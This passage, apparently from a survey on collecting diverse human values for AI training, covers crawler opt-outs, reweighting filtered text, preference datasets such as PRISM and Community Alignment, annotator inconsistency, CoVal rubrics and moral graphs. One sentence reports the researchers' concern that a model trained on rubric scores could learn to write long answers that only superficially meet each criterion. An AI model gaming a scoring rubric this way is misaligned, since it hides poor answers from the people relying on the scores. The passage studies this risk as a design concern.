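CommonLID falls somewhere in between. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues worked with more than 80 annotators, mostly language technology researchers, and offered authorship of the paper to anyone who labelled 100 documents. The organisers wrote the guidelines, and one of them, a British English speaker, settled conflicting labels. The organisers wanted contributors to own their data, yet the open licence lets anybody use it. Contributors have no veto, though they do get credit as authors, which matters to a young researcher.

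### Who can say no

Most people whose writing ends up in a crawl never joined a data-collection project. Site owners can refuse on their behalf through robots.txt, a file that specifies which pages crawlers may fetch. Compliance is voluntary, but the main AI companies appear to comply.

Refusals have grown quickly. The Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group of researchers, examined about 14,000 web domains and reported in 2024 that within a year owners had closed off more than 5 percent of C4's text, and over 28 percent of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) reports that in 2025, 10.6 percent of the million most visited websites fully blocked OpenAI's training crawler, as did 25.2 percent of the top thousand.

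These refusals protect some stakeholders, but they also change which text is left. Among news outlets rated high for factual reporting, 55.4 percent blocked OpenAI's crawler, compared with 3.7 percent of those rated low. The highly rated outlets' share of FineWeb, the source corpus for FineWeb-Edu, fell from 0.46 percent in a 2020 crawl to 0.26 percent in a 2025 crawl. Blocking probably contributed, but other changes in the crawl could have too.

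Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found no decline in educational quality. The share of FineWeb that scored at least 3 rose from 8.3 percent before 2022 to 9.7 percent afterwards. This is only mildly reassuring, because the score comes from the kind of classifier that a Wikipedia-like style can influence.

A refusal through robots.txt also expresses the site owner's wishes, which may not be the writers'. *Le Monde* and the *Wall Street Journal* admit OpenAI's crawlers under licensing deals while blocking others. The owner of a tenants' forum could block every crawler, or could sell access to posts without their writers' agreement. Some people prefer to have their pages left out of training, as Lucy and colleagues note, and a developer who treats every missing page as an injustice will override that preference.

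### Putting the missing text back

A developer who finds that community B has fallen to 2 of 56 pages can restore its share to 10 percent in three main ways.

| Remedy | What the developer does | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | Trains on each of B's 2 pages three times | The model absorbs whatever is odd about those 2 pages |
| Relaxing the filter | Keeps 6 of B's 10 original pages | Some of the 4 extra pages are spam or abuse |
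| New collection | Pays or asks B's members for 4 new pages | The pages reflect only the people who took part |

Reweighting is easy, but the developer has to know which pages are B's, and labels of this kind are unreliable. *FineWeb-CLaR* (2026) adds region labels to FineWeb based on web addresses, and warns against treating the labels as the author's location. If a developer chose pages with the dialect model that Deas and colleagues checked, more than half of the extra weight could go to pages without any feature of the dialect. Even correctly labelled pages can be unrepresentative. At least 12 percent of the documents labelled as African American Language in C4 overlapped substantially with hip hop lyrics, and a model trained on them three times may learn a caricature of the dialect.

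The risk of relaxing a filter depends on the filter. C4's blocklist removed many pages that the native speakers considered stereotyping or unsuitable for a model to imitate, though they barely agreed on which pages these were. Dropping it would let some of those pages back in. Quality classifiers do much less to keep out abuse. When Stranisci and Hardmeier tested one based on Wikipedia, it kept about 90 percent of the sentences that other filters had flagged as toxic. Relaxing such a classifier would mainly let in more low-quality text. *propella-1* (2026) suggests a separate threshold for each language, because a single one can be too strict for some languages and too lenient for others.

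Collecting new text gives people the most say in what a model learns from, but it produces relatively little data. CommonLID contains about 80 million characters, while recent models train on trillions of tokens. Datasets of this size are more useful for testing filters and fine-tuning than for pretraining.

A community doesn't always want a model to learn from more of its text. Deas and colleagues cite research in which African American users preferred chatbots that answered in mainstream English, though they may still want a chatbot to understand their own dialect. Collecting more of their writing without consent would also put their privacy at risk.

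Stranisci and colleagues recommend that developers publish how often each word list flags text about different groups, whichever remedy they choose. The housing office could similarly test its filter on a few hundred tenant messages from each group, count how many the filter drops, and ask tenants to read those before anyone deletes them.

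## Collecting preference comparisons from a range of people

People's values also enter a model through annotators, who usually compare two to four of its answers to each prompt. The model generates each answer separately and chooses each token partly at random, so the answers are rarely identical. A setting called temperature controls how random those choices are.

In the housing office, the prompt might come from a tenant whose landlord ignores her broken boiler. One answer suggests a polite letter, and another suggests reporting him to the city. A tenant who picks between them seems to be deciding how the chatbot will behave, but somebody has already decided:

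- who annotates;
- which prompts they see;
- which answers they can choose from;
- whether the instructions ask for their own opinion or for a judgment by the developer's rules;
- whether the dataset keeps each person's choice or merges the choices into one.

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025) varied the annotators' demographics, the rating scale and the treatment of disagreement, and found that these decisions can change how the trained model behaves.

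### PRISM

Early datasets came from small groups. Anthropic's 2022 HH ("helpful" and "harmless") dataset contains about 169,000 comparisons by 115 annotators, 28 of whom made most of the choices.

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Participants first described their background, their values and how they thought a model should behave. Each then held about six conversations: two on any subject, two on something that reflected their values and two on something controversial in their community. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the software recorded the position as a score from 1 to 100 that the participant could not see. A code links each rating to the participant's profile.

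The ranking of the models depended on which participants the researchers counted. Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall, and Llama 7B ranked seven places lower among those in Asia. Although these models are long out of date, the differences between people probably remain.

Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting a small group of participants choose one model for everybody. When 100 white Americans chose, average satisfaction across the whole US sample was, if anything, higher than when a representative 100 chose, but non-white participants were worse off. A developer who checked only the average would have preferred the all-white panel. No single model pleased most people, either, since even the most popular one in the US was a participant's favourite only 45 percent of the time when shown beside three others.

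Although PRISM recruited participants from many countries, they were all English-speaking crowdworkers and were disproportionately white, Western and educated. Two of the largest groups came from the UK and the US because the recruitment company offered census-matched samples only for those countries. *PLURAL* (2026), which introduces a newer dataset covering several countries, describes PRISM as leaning heavily towards the West and lacking diversity in values.

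### When nobody offers the answer people want

A wider pool of annotators cannot help if none of the answers offered expresses what they want. The annotator mentioned earlier had to choose between a care home and a paid carer for an ageing mother, when in his family she would move in with her children. If a developer recruited a thousand more people from families like his, the dataset would still contain no votes for moving in, and the extra votes would only make the preference for paid carers look more certain.

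In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Meta, tested how often this happens. They chose 60 everyday requests, such as "Who were the Normans?" and "Help me talk to my mom", and prepared four short answers to each. Three expressed different values, one at each end of a scale and one in the middle. The fourth was the ordinary answer from Meta's Llama 3.3.

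For 70 percent of the requests, the scale was one of two that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey. The first scale runs from traditional values, such as religion, family ties and respect for authority, to secular-rational ones, such as reason and individual choice. The second runs from survival values, such as economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as autonomy, diversity and a say in decisions.

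The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of five countries: the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each sample matched its country by age, gender, education and region. Participants saw 20 of the requests in a local language (in India, Hindi or English) and picked their favourite answer to each. A choice scored 0 if the answer was at the traditional or survival end of a scale, 0.5 if it was in the middle and 1 if it was at the other end. Zhang and colleagues then averaged each person's scores on each scale.

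They then had 21 models answer the same requests freely. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, scored each answer by comparing it with the middle answer people had seen.

In each of the five countries, people's scores spread over all four combinations of values in much the same way. Most of the disagreement was therefore between people in the same country, and a separate model for each country would do little to resolve it. The models tested, by contrast, gave almost only secular-rational and self-expression answers in English. They leaned the same way less strongly in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some moved towards traditional and survival answers.

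### What the 41 percent means

The study's best-known result is that the models' English answers matched only 41 percent of human preference scores. Zhang and colleagues took the lowest score that any model had on each scale and counted the people who scored at least that high on both, so the figure is not the share of answers that people liked. In one respect the method overstates the match, because it counts people who were more secular or more focused on self-expression than any model.

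It is harsh in another way, because the main analysis leaves out every case in which a participant picked the ordinary Llama answer. Americans did so 61 percent of the time, Italians 53, French participants 51, Brazilians 45 and Indians 35. Zhang and colleagues had a good reason for this, since the Llama answer usually expressed secular-rational or self-expression values, and including it would have given those values two of the four options. But leaving these choices out also discards most of what the Americans chose. If a participant picked the ordinary answer for 15 of her 20 requests, only the other five choices count.

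The 41 percent figure therefore probably overstates how badly ordinary answers suit people. Some mismatch remains, however, when the Llama choices are included again. People's scores then lean towards self-expression, but a substantial minority in each country stays on the survival side, and traditional and secular-rational choices remain balanced.

### Making the answers differ

Preference datasets need candidate answers that differ in the values they express. With ordinary sampling, a set of four answers included at least one traditional answer for only 15 percent of the requests, on average across models, and at least one survival answer for 30 percent. If each answer independently has the same chance *p* of being traditional, then

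$$1-(1-p)^4 = 0.15, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx 0.04$$

At that rate, an annotator would have to read about 23 answers per request for 60 percent of the sets to include a traditional one. The real number would be higher, because some requests hardly ever produce a traditional answer. Raising the sampling temperature doesn't reliably help, because answers can vary more in wording and still express the same values.

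Zhang and colleagues instead propose negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. They ask one model to write all four answers together, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values". Coverage of traditional values rose from 15 to 60 percent, and of survival values from 30 to 53 percent, although neither appears in the instruction.

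GPT-4o's answers to "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" show the difference. The four answers sampled separately all began with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. When GPT-4o wrote the answers together, one suggested that the user might need a break, another proposed five minutes of work, and a third said that life isn't all about productivity.

To test whether this improves training, Zhang and colleagues took the prompts from PRISM and had GPT-4o pick whichever answer best expressed a given value. They then trained two Llama models on these choices and had GPT-4o compare the trained models' answers with the originals'. A win rate of 50 percent means that training made no difference. For the larger model, trained directly on the comparisons, the win rates were:

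| Value that training aimed for | PRISM's original answers, from 21 models | Answers that one model wrote together |
|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 51.9% | 64.0% |
| Traditional | 52.9% | 81.6% |
| Self-expression | 61.5% | 87.1% |
| Survival | 60.0% | 85.2% |

The new answers beat PRISM's originals in 31 of 32 comparisons across all the training methods, both models and all four values, so asking one model for varied answers was more useful than sampling 21 models separately.

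### The Community Alignment dataset

Zhang and colleagues used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset from the same five countries. Annotators wrote some of the prompts themselves and had others in common, so researchers can see how much people disagree about the same answers. They were told to rely only on their own opinion and ignore what the company might want. They also explained their choice for 44 percent of the comparisons.

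| | HH | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Typical (median) conversations per annotator | Unknown | 6 | 26 |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |
| Keeps each person's choices | No | Yes | Yes |

Recruitment was less successful than it was for the survey. Annotators in every country needed some English because the instructions and explanations were in English. People over 55 struggled with the software and often needed help by video call. In India, 69 percent of the annotators were men. In the United States, only 8 percent had no education beyond secondary school. The dataset includes a subset of 2,215 people who roughly match their countries by age, gender and ethnicity, but not by education or politics. *Who Should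 We Listen to More?* (2026) cites a method that picks which annotators to ask in order to capture more diverse judgments, but such a method can pick only from the people a project has recruited.

The choice of shared prompts also matters. Zhang and colleagues had a model draft them and told it to avoid politics, health, hate speech and human rights, among other subjects. This is understandable for a company that publishes the results, but it excludes many of the subjects on which people's values conflict most. Annotators could raise these subjects in their own prompts, but usually nobody else judged the same answers.

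### Two dimensions and one judge

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that two scales cannot describe everything people value. They chose broad scales to show that ordinary sampling fails even on these, and two are enough to show that. They also acknowledge that the evidence for their own method is weaker because they tested it on the same two scales.

The survival scale is a particularly odd measure for chatbot answers because the description given to GPT-4o combines concern for economic security with an ethnocentric outlook and low tolerance. A man who wants the cheapest hotel in Miami may just be short of money, but his choice puts him on the same side of the scale as people who distrust foreigners.

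The judge, GPT-4o, also made mistakes. On the prepared answers, it agreed with the researchers' labels 88 to 91 percent of the time for survival and self-expression, but only 80 to 84 percent for traditional and secular-rational. On 120 comparisons from PRISM, it was right about 78 percent of the time for the first pair and 86 percent for the second. These errors matter for the 41 percent figure, which depends on where the judge places each model. They matter less for the training experiment, because GPT-4o both chose the preferred answers and graded the trained models. That experiment tested whether a model could learn one judge's preferences, even imperfect ones, and with ordinary answers it mostly couldn't. However, no religious person checked whether the "traditional" model had become more useful to them or just mentioned God more often.

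A model that writes "diverse" answers can still omit or caricature views that were rare in its training text. Before their main survey, Zhang and colleagues ran a smaller study with about 200 people in each country, who could describe a better answer whenever none of the prepared ones suited them. Collecting such answers regularly would be slower than asking a model, but it could produce answers that the model would never write.

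### When several answers are acceptable

Choosing a single winner also hides that people may find more than one answer acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to mark each of three answers to a prompt as acceptable or not. Three people judged each of the 107 prompts. The paper's opening example is the year of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia, which includes Sabah and Sarawak, was formed in 1963, so both years can be acceptable.

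For 79 percent of the prompts, at least two of the three answers had majority support, and keeping only the winner would have discarded the others. Chua and colleagues interpret this as a sign of different but valid cultural perspectives. The number alone doesn't support that, because the participants accepted 65 percent of all answers. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, at least two answers would have had majority support for about 80 percent of the prompts. The participants' written reasons are better evidence, since some describe coherent local or practical grounds for an answer that lost.

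Even so, asking people to choose one answer would have recorded many acceptable answers as rejected. In the housing office, a tenant may think the polite letter and the report to the city are both fine. If she has to pick one, the dataset makes the other look like bad advice.

### Preferences that may not exist

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that annotators often have no preferences to record, contrary to what everything so far assumes. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people give opinions on questions they have never considered, and may answer differently a few months later.

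Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of ratings in PRISM where one person had scored nearly the same material twice. In 136 of these pairs (20 percent), the two scores differed by at least 15 points. One participant saw the same friendly offer of help in reply to "Hello" on three occasions and rated it 10, 50 and 100. It is hard to imagine what value could explain such different scores.

In 44 of the 136 cases, the prompt, the answer and the model were all identical. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these by hand:

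- 25 were "non-attitudes", where the person probably had no preference at all, as with the greeting.
- 14 were constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever seems important at that moment. One person gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 points and then 54. The answer could seem balanced on one day and evasive on another.
- 4 looked like carelessness, such as a score of 91 for a reply that only repeated the user's words.
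- 1 seemed to be a real but unsettled opinion about politics.

We can't tell from these proportions how common non-attitudes are among annotators, because the 44 cases include only people who had contradicted themselves. Sorting the cases also required guessing what people were thinking, as Ghafouri and colleagues admit. PRISM's participants rated several answers side by side, so the same greeting may have looked better or worse depending on the other answers. A slider also registers small changes of mood that a simple choice would not.

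The wording of requests also affected people's ratings. PluriHarms is a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests were. Ghafouri and colleagues compared the ratings for three pairs of these requests that they considered equivalent. A person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 71 percent of cases, but differed by more than 30 points in 17 percent. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate its boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

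### Telling no preference from real disagreement

A single rating cannot show whether a preference is stable. Suppose three tenants rate an answer that suggests reporting the landlord, then rate it again a month later. The first gives it 85 and then 80, the second 20 and then 25, and the third 15 and then 90. The first two consistently disagree, and a developer should keep both views. The developer can learn little about what the third tenant wants from her ratings. Averaging the ratings in each round would hide both the disagreement between the first two tenants and the third tenant's inconsistency.

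Ghafouri and colleagues propose measuring each annotator's consistency over the repeated items. With a tolerance of 15 points, this is

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{\text{repeated items with both ratings within 15 points}}{\text{all repeated items}}$$

They suggest four kinds of repetition, which reveal different problems:

| What the developer repeats | What a large change suggests |
|---|---|
| The same item at another time | The person has no preference |
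| The same request in other words | The person forms a preference from the wording |
| The same answers in another order | The person picks the first one that will do |
| Other questions about the same value | The person has no settled position on that value |

These checks don't detect people who consistently interpret the question differently. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both will be consistent, and their disagreement will look like a conflict of values. The developer has to ask them what they meant, for instance in an interview.

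Unstable ratings cancel out over many annotators only if they swing equally in both directions, but in PluriHarms the less consistent half of annotators rated requests as 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on 18.6 percent of the prompts.

Measuring raters' consistency is useful, but inconsistency is a poor reason to remove people automatically. Someone who rates almost everything as extremely harmful will look very consistent because their ratings have little room to differ. Someone who judges each case separately has more chances to contradict themselves. A consistency filter could remove tolerant people along with careless ones, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering produces a better reward model. It seems safer to give unstable answers less weight or to ask those people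 again.

### Why to publish each person's choices

A developer can make these checks only if the dataset records who gave which answer. Ghafouri and colleagues could reanalyse PRISM because Kirk and colleagues had published every rating with a code for the person who gave it. Most preference datasets don't allow this. Xu, Santosh T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in another paper titled *Position*, point out that the major public ones have a single annotator per item or merge several annotators' answers into one label.

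Averaging people's ratings hides how much they disagree. If five tenants each rate an answer 3 out of 5, the average is 3. If two give it 1, two give it 5 and one gives it 3, the average is still 3, even though two people strongly dislike the answer. A reward model trained on the averages cannot distinguish these cases. Such splits are common. Xu and colleagues cite an analysis of two datasets in which annotators disagreed on over 30 percent of the examples, and error alone explained less than a quarter of the disagreement. HelpSteer2, one of the two datasets, initially included only average scores from five annotators, and the individual scores were added later.

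Individual labels also let later users correct a skewed sample by giving more weight to underrepresented groups, or combine the votes differently, neither of which is possible with only an average.

Collecting detailed profiles puts participants' privacy at risk. PRISM's conversations cover religion, abortion and family life, and a profile with someone's age, country and beliefs could identify them even without a name. Kirk and colleagues replaced names with codes and forbade users of the dataset to identify participants, but acknowledge that risks remain. The housing office would have a harder problem, because anyone who knows a building could recognise its only elderly Somali tenant. It could keep the individual ratings on its own system, let approved researchers use them, and publish figures only for groups large enough to hide each member.

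### Judging a preference dataset

Before training on a preference dataset, a developer should be able to answer these questions:

- Who annotated, in which languages, and how many people came from the smallest group that the system will serve?
- Who wrote the prompts, and which subjects did they exclude?
- How often did the answers include one that each group would actually want, and could annotators accept several or reject them all?
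- Did the instructions ask for people's own opinions?
- Did the same people see some items twice, and how much did their ratings change?
- Did several people judge the same answers, and does the dataset keep each person's choice, with their consent?

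## Recording reasons and values instead of choices alone

Suppose two tenants, Dana and Miriam, compare the chatbot's answers about a broken boiler, and both pick the one that suggests reporting the landlord to the city. Dana thinks landlords who break the law should face consequences. Miriam would prefer to send a polite letter, but her written English is poor. If the chatbot later offers to write the letter, Miriam will want that and Dana won't. A reward model trained only on their choices could not predict this, or distinguish Dana's strong preference from Miriam's weak one.

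*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a ranking of options cannot record the reasons behind it, so a value looks the same as an impulse, an addiction or a response to social pressure. Research on value alignment mostly uses such rankings anyway. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers and found that 79 percent never explained what they meant by values, while 82 percent used preferences as a stand-in. The second figure is high partly because they found the papers by following citations from four influential works on training models with human feedback, which usually relies on preferences.

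### What people write when nobody gives them options

The simplest way to record people's values is to ask about them. Besides rating answers, PRISM's 1,500 participants wrote two to five sentences telling an AI model how to behave. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) checked these texts against a list of values and marked whether each person asked for a value, rejected it or was unclear about it.

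Truthfulness was the most common request, made by 49 percent of participants. Most other values were each requested by fewer than a quarter. People meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted claims with sources, some wanted expert opinion, and some wanted the model to voice unpopular views. A tenant who asks whether she may withhold rent could get three "truthful" answers, one quoting the statute, one reporting what housing lawyers advise, and one explaining why a tenants' union thinks the lawyers are wrong.

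Participants disagreed about how human a model should seem and how strict its safety limits should be. Many also distinguished between what a model should do by default and on request. For example, someone who wants jokes only when she asks for them can't express that by choosing between a funny answer and a serious one.

These texts average 40 words, so they record what came to mind first. The 51 percent who didn't mention truthfulness presumably want it too. Reading the texts also takes judgment, and two people who coded the same sample agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa (a measure similar to Krippendorff's alpha) of 0.49. Developers know that people want accurate answers but have found it hard to provide them, so Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale go too far when they suggest that models' persistent false statements show a failure to identify what people want.

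### How CoVal collects reasons

In January 2026 OpenAI released CoVal, a dataset that pairs prompts with rubrics (lists of criteria for judging an answer). Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026, *CoVal*) made it from a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. OpenAI also used the survey to revise its model specification.

The prompts were synthetic, and covered subjects where OpenAI's own rules leave room for disagreement, such as fairness, empathy and political neutrality. For each prompt, a model first came up with different views of the ideal answer and then wrote answers to match. Participants saw up to 20 prompts. For each one, they:

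1. ranked four of these answers;
2. rated six ready-made criteria from -10 to 10, where the sign meant "do this" or "avoid this" and the size showed how much they cared;
3. wrote and rated criteria of their own, if they wished.

Each criterion that a participant wrote has only one rating, because nobody else saw it. Language models then removed unusable entries, such as "+1" or a request to both be neutral and take a side. This left 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria.

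The full version of CoVal keeps all of these criteria, including ones that conflict. One prompt comes from a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead and wants to avoid hiring them without being sued. On average, participants wanted the model to state a clear moral objection, but also to keep a neutral tone and not scold him. It would be hard, but perhaps possible, for a response to do both.

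The core version has up to four criteria per prompt. A language model, with human review, rewrites every criterion as something to do, merges duplicates and selects the highest-rated ones that are compatible. For the hiring prompt, the core criteria are to warn the manager about legal penalties, challenge the stereotype, point out the business advantages of women in leadership and not encourage men-only advertisements. The core version omits the moral objection and the neutral tone.

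### How CoVal turns ratings into a score

To score an answer with the full rubric, Hitzig and colleagues add up the contributions of every criterion that the answer meets. If *n* people rated a criterion, then

$$\text{contribution} = \text{mean rating} \times \sqrt[4]{n}$$

A criterion that 16 people rated +6 on average contributes 6 × 2 = 12, because the fourth root of 16 is 2. A criterion that one person wrote and rated +9 contributes 9 × 1 = 9. The total is then divided by the highest total any answer could reach.

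The fourth root is a compromise between two simpler rules, and the choice of rule decides how much a lone voice counts:

| Rule | +6 from 16 people | +9 from one person |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rating only | 6 | 9 |
| Mean rating times fourth root | 12 | 9 |
| Sum of all ratings | 96 | 9 |

Hitzig and colleagues chose the fourth root to give more weight, "with diminishing returns", to criteria that more people had rated. They say there is no single correct way to combine preferences. Their rule gives fairly generous weight to a criterion that only one person thought of. It handles disagreement much worse, because a criterion that eight people rate +9 and eight rate -9 contributes nothing. The full dataset includes the ratings, so other researchers can look for such splits.

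An answer's core score is the share of core criteria it meets, so an answer that meets three out of four scores 75 percent.

### Whether the scores predict what people prefer

Hitzig and colleagues tested the scores on new answers to 140 of the prompts. A language model rewrote the crowd's favourite answer to each prompt twice, once to meet more of the rubric and once just to be clearer and more helpful. Then 982 people, including 297 who had not been in the first survey, ranked both rewrites and the original.

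When two answers had different scores, people preferred the one with the higher score a little over 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The scores matched the crowd's average ordering more often, on about 75 percent of the pairs. Much of that difference comes from people disagreeing with each other. If seven out of ten tenants prefer the polite letter, a score that ranks it higher matches the crowd's ordering but is wrong about the other three tenants.

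Large differences between scores predicted people's choices much more reliably than small ones, which predicted little. This is decent evidence that the criteria capture something people care about. But the study doesn't show that reasons predict preferences better than choices do, because Hitzig and colleagues report no comparison with a reward model trained on the rankings alone.

### How the core version favours dominant views

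The full and core scores performed almost equally well in this test. This is weak evidence that the core is a harmless simplification, because a test of agreement with the crowd can hardly detect the loss of a view that few people in the crowd hold.

Suppose 16 tenants rate the criterion "advise the tenant to report the landlord to the city". Fourteen give it +7. Two who rent without a contract give it -10, because an inspection could cost them their home. The mean is

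$$\frac{14 \times 7 + 2 \times (-10)}{16} \approx 4.9$$

This may well be high enough for the core rubric. If the two tenants had also written "never suggest contacting the city", that criterion would conflict with the popular one and probably be dropped. A better criterion, "warn that an inspection can lead to eviction", is compatible with reporting the landlord and might be kept, but only if one of the tenants thought of it.

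Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core often reflects the dominant views among their participants. One of their prompts comes from a parent who wants help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay", without saying what those beliefs are. The core rubric requires the answer to affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones, and some parents who ask this question would disagree. But the requirement is written in the rubric, so anyone who objects can delete it and recalculate the scores.

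Someone also has to judge whether an answer meets a criterion. In the published scores, GPT-5-Chat, an older OpenAI model, gets credit for affirming that same-sex relationships are equally legitimate. Its answer urges kindness and respect but leaves a blank for what the family believes.

Rubrics can be used for training as well as testing. *RubricHub* (2026) describes about 110,000 rubrics written by models. Training on them raised a small open model, Qwen3-14B, above GPT-5 on HealthBench, a test of health advice. Machine-written rubrics are much cheaper than CoVal's, but they can be made without any public input. Hitzig and colleagues are wary of training directly on CoVal scores, because a model could learn to write long answers that address each criterion only superficially.

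### Interviewing people about their values

CoVal's criteria apply only to the prompts for which people rated them. A tenant's question about mould would need a new rubric, even if her concerns were the same as in the boiler case. Moral Graph Elicitation is meant to record values that carry over from one question to another. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) developed it with support from OpenAI and describe it in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*

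They borrow their definition from the philosopher Charles Taylor, for whom values are criteria people use in choosing that are "not merely instrumental". Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend may want one that is open and is quiet enough for an intimate talk. Being open is only a practical condition, but intimacy is part of what she cares about in the friendship, so only intimacy counts as a value.

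A participant starts by telling a chatbot, built on OpenAI's GPT-4, how ChatGPT should respond to a difficult question, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. People often reply with a rule or a slogan, so the chatbot asks what the rule is meant to protect, when the person last acted on it, or whom they admire for living by it. It keeps returning to what the person pays attention to when making such a choice.

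The result is a values card, with a title, a short summary and a list of things for the model to attend to. For example, the card "Igniting Curiosity" lists moments when a user's eyes light up and opportunities to guide the user towards their passions. A chatbot can't see a user's eyes, which suggests that some cards suit human advisers better than models. Participants can ask for changes to their card. If an existing card seems to express the same value, the software shows them that one instead.

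Lists like these are more precise than single words. Klingefjord and colleagues show three cards that could all be called "honesty". One is about matching claims to evidence, another about preventing misunderstandings, and the third about speaking from the heart. Such lists would help with the conflicting requests for "truthfulness" in PRISM.

However, the definition deliberately excludes most needs. Miriam's need for help with written English is instrumental, so the interview would move past it to something deeper. For a housing chatbot, that need may matter more than anything on her card. With CoVal, she could write "offer to draft the letter" and give it a 10.

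### The moral graph

Participants then judge how the cards relate. GPT-4 writes a short story about a person who used to act on one value and now acts on another, and participants say whether that person has become wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues consider value A wiser than value B in a given context if someone who has learned to choose by A no longer needs B there, because A clarifies what was important about B or balances it with other concerns.

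If most participants agree and few think the opposite, the software draws an arrow from B to A, labelled with the context. The cards and arrows together form the moral graph.

One of the trial's questions came from a parent whose ten-year-old spends all his time at the computer and won't do his homework. Take three of the cards that people produced:

- "Inspiring Discipline", which recommends role models and strategies for discipline;
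- "Igniting Curiosity";
- a card about fostering a healthy family environment.

For situations that involve motivation, participants agreed on an arrow from discipline to curiosity. In the story, the parent had wanted discipline because it gives a child a sense of achievement, and realised that curiosity can lead to that sense of achievement more effectively. There is no arrow between curiosity and a healthy family environment, because a parent who moved from one to the other would be turning to a different concern rather than understanding the same one better.

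Klingefjord and colleagues find the best card for a context with PageRank, the method Google first used to rank web pages by their links. A card gains more from an arrow if the card at the other end also has strong support. If people judge A wiser than B, and others judge D wiser than A, D benefits from both judgments. A simple vote for a favourite card would not count this indirect support.

### The trial with 500 Americans

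Klingefjord and colleagues tried the method on 500 Americans, matched to the population by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three questions, one of which asked what weapons the rioters carried at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Participants typically took 15 minutes, and 97 percent ended up with a values card. The finished graph had 85 cards and 100 arrows.

Afterwards, 89.1 percent said they felt well represented. Klingefjord and colleagues also set out six criteria for an alignment target, their term for whatever a developer trains a model to follow, and argue that the moral graph does well on all of them:

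| Criterion | What it requires | Main evidence from the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | People affected by the model endorse its values | 89.1 percent felt well represented |
| Robust | Outsiders can't easily manipulate the values | People who began with slogans felt as well represented as others |
| Fine-grained | The values give clear guidance in each situation | Cards list what to attend to, and arrows have contexts |
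| Generalizable | The values apply to new situations | People chose cards from other questions as often as from their own, about 38 percent of the time |
| Auditable | People can inspect and trace the values | Each card leads back to participants' interviews |
| Scalable | More participants produce wiser values | One card from people with relevant experience rose as votes came in |

The strongest evidence is for legitimacy. Klingefjord and colleagues also ran two comparison groups of 300 people on Polis, an online tool where participants submit short statements and vote on each other's. The interview method scored higher on every question about legitimacy. But 15 minutes of close attention from a chatbot could make people feel represented whatever happened to their answers. A third group that had the interview but never saw a graph would have helped to separate the effect of the interview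 from that of the graph.

The evidence for the other results is weaker. Nobody in the trial tried to manipulate the graph, so the robustness result is little evidence that it would withstand an organised campaign. The evidence that the method scales rests on the "Informed Autonomy" card, the most common one among women who said they had had or considered an abortion. It came from 22 percent of 60 conversations, or about 13 people. Two of the criteria also conflict. If a card from the parenting question suits a question about abortion just as well, it applies widely but can't give very specific guidance on either.

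### What participants mean by "wiser"

The graph depends on participants sharing one idea of wisdom, and the trial gives only indirect evidence that they do. Klingefjord and colleagues found just one small cycle, where following the arrows leads back to the starting point. In an earlier report on the trial, Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, only 2 of 71 possible arrows failed because people disagreed about the direction. People who judged by unrelated standards would have produced more cycles and more disagreement.

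However, participants always judged the two cards through a story in which the change already made sense, because GPT-4 was instructed to present it as a plausible gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues admit that this doesn't guarantee that participants understood "wiser" as the researchers did. A good check would show other participants an equally skilful story in the opposite direction, about a parent who tried curiosity and realised that her son needed discipline first. If most of them also found her wiser, the arrows would mainly reflect the storytelling.

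Participants also saw their own card beside one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and 89 percent said that theirs was in a fair position. An appendix to the paper describes this as 89 percent endorsing the wiser value ahead of their own. That is a different claim, because a participant can accept the position as fair and still think that the others were wrong.

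The method is least suited to conflicts of interest. Klingefjord and colleagues expect that some questions have no balancing value because one side must lose, and they suggest separate models or an ordinary vote for those. One such question may be whether the housing office should show landlords' complaint records to the public. Tenants and landlords might agree on a card about fairness and still want opposite outcomes.

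### How much the interviewer shapes the answers

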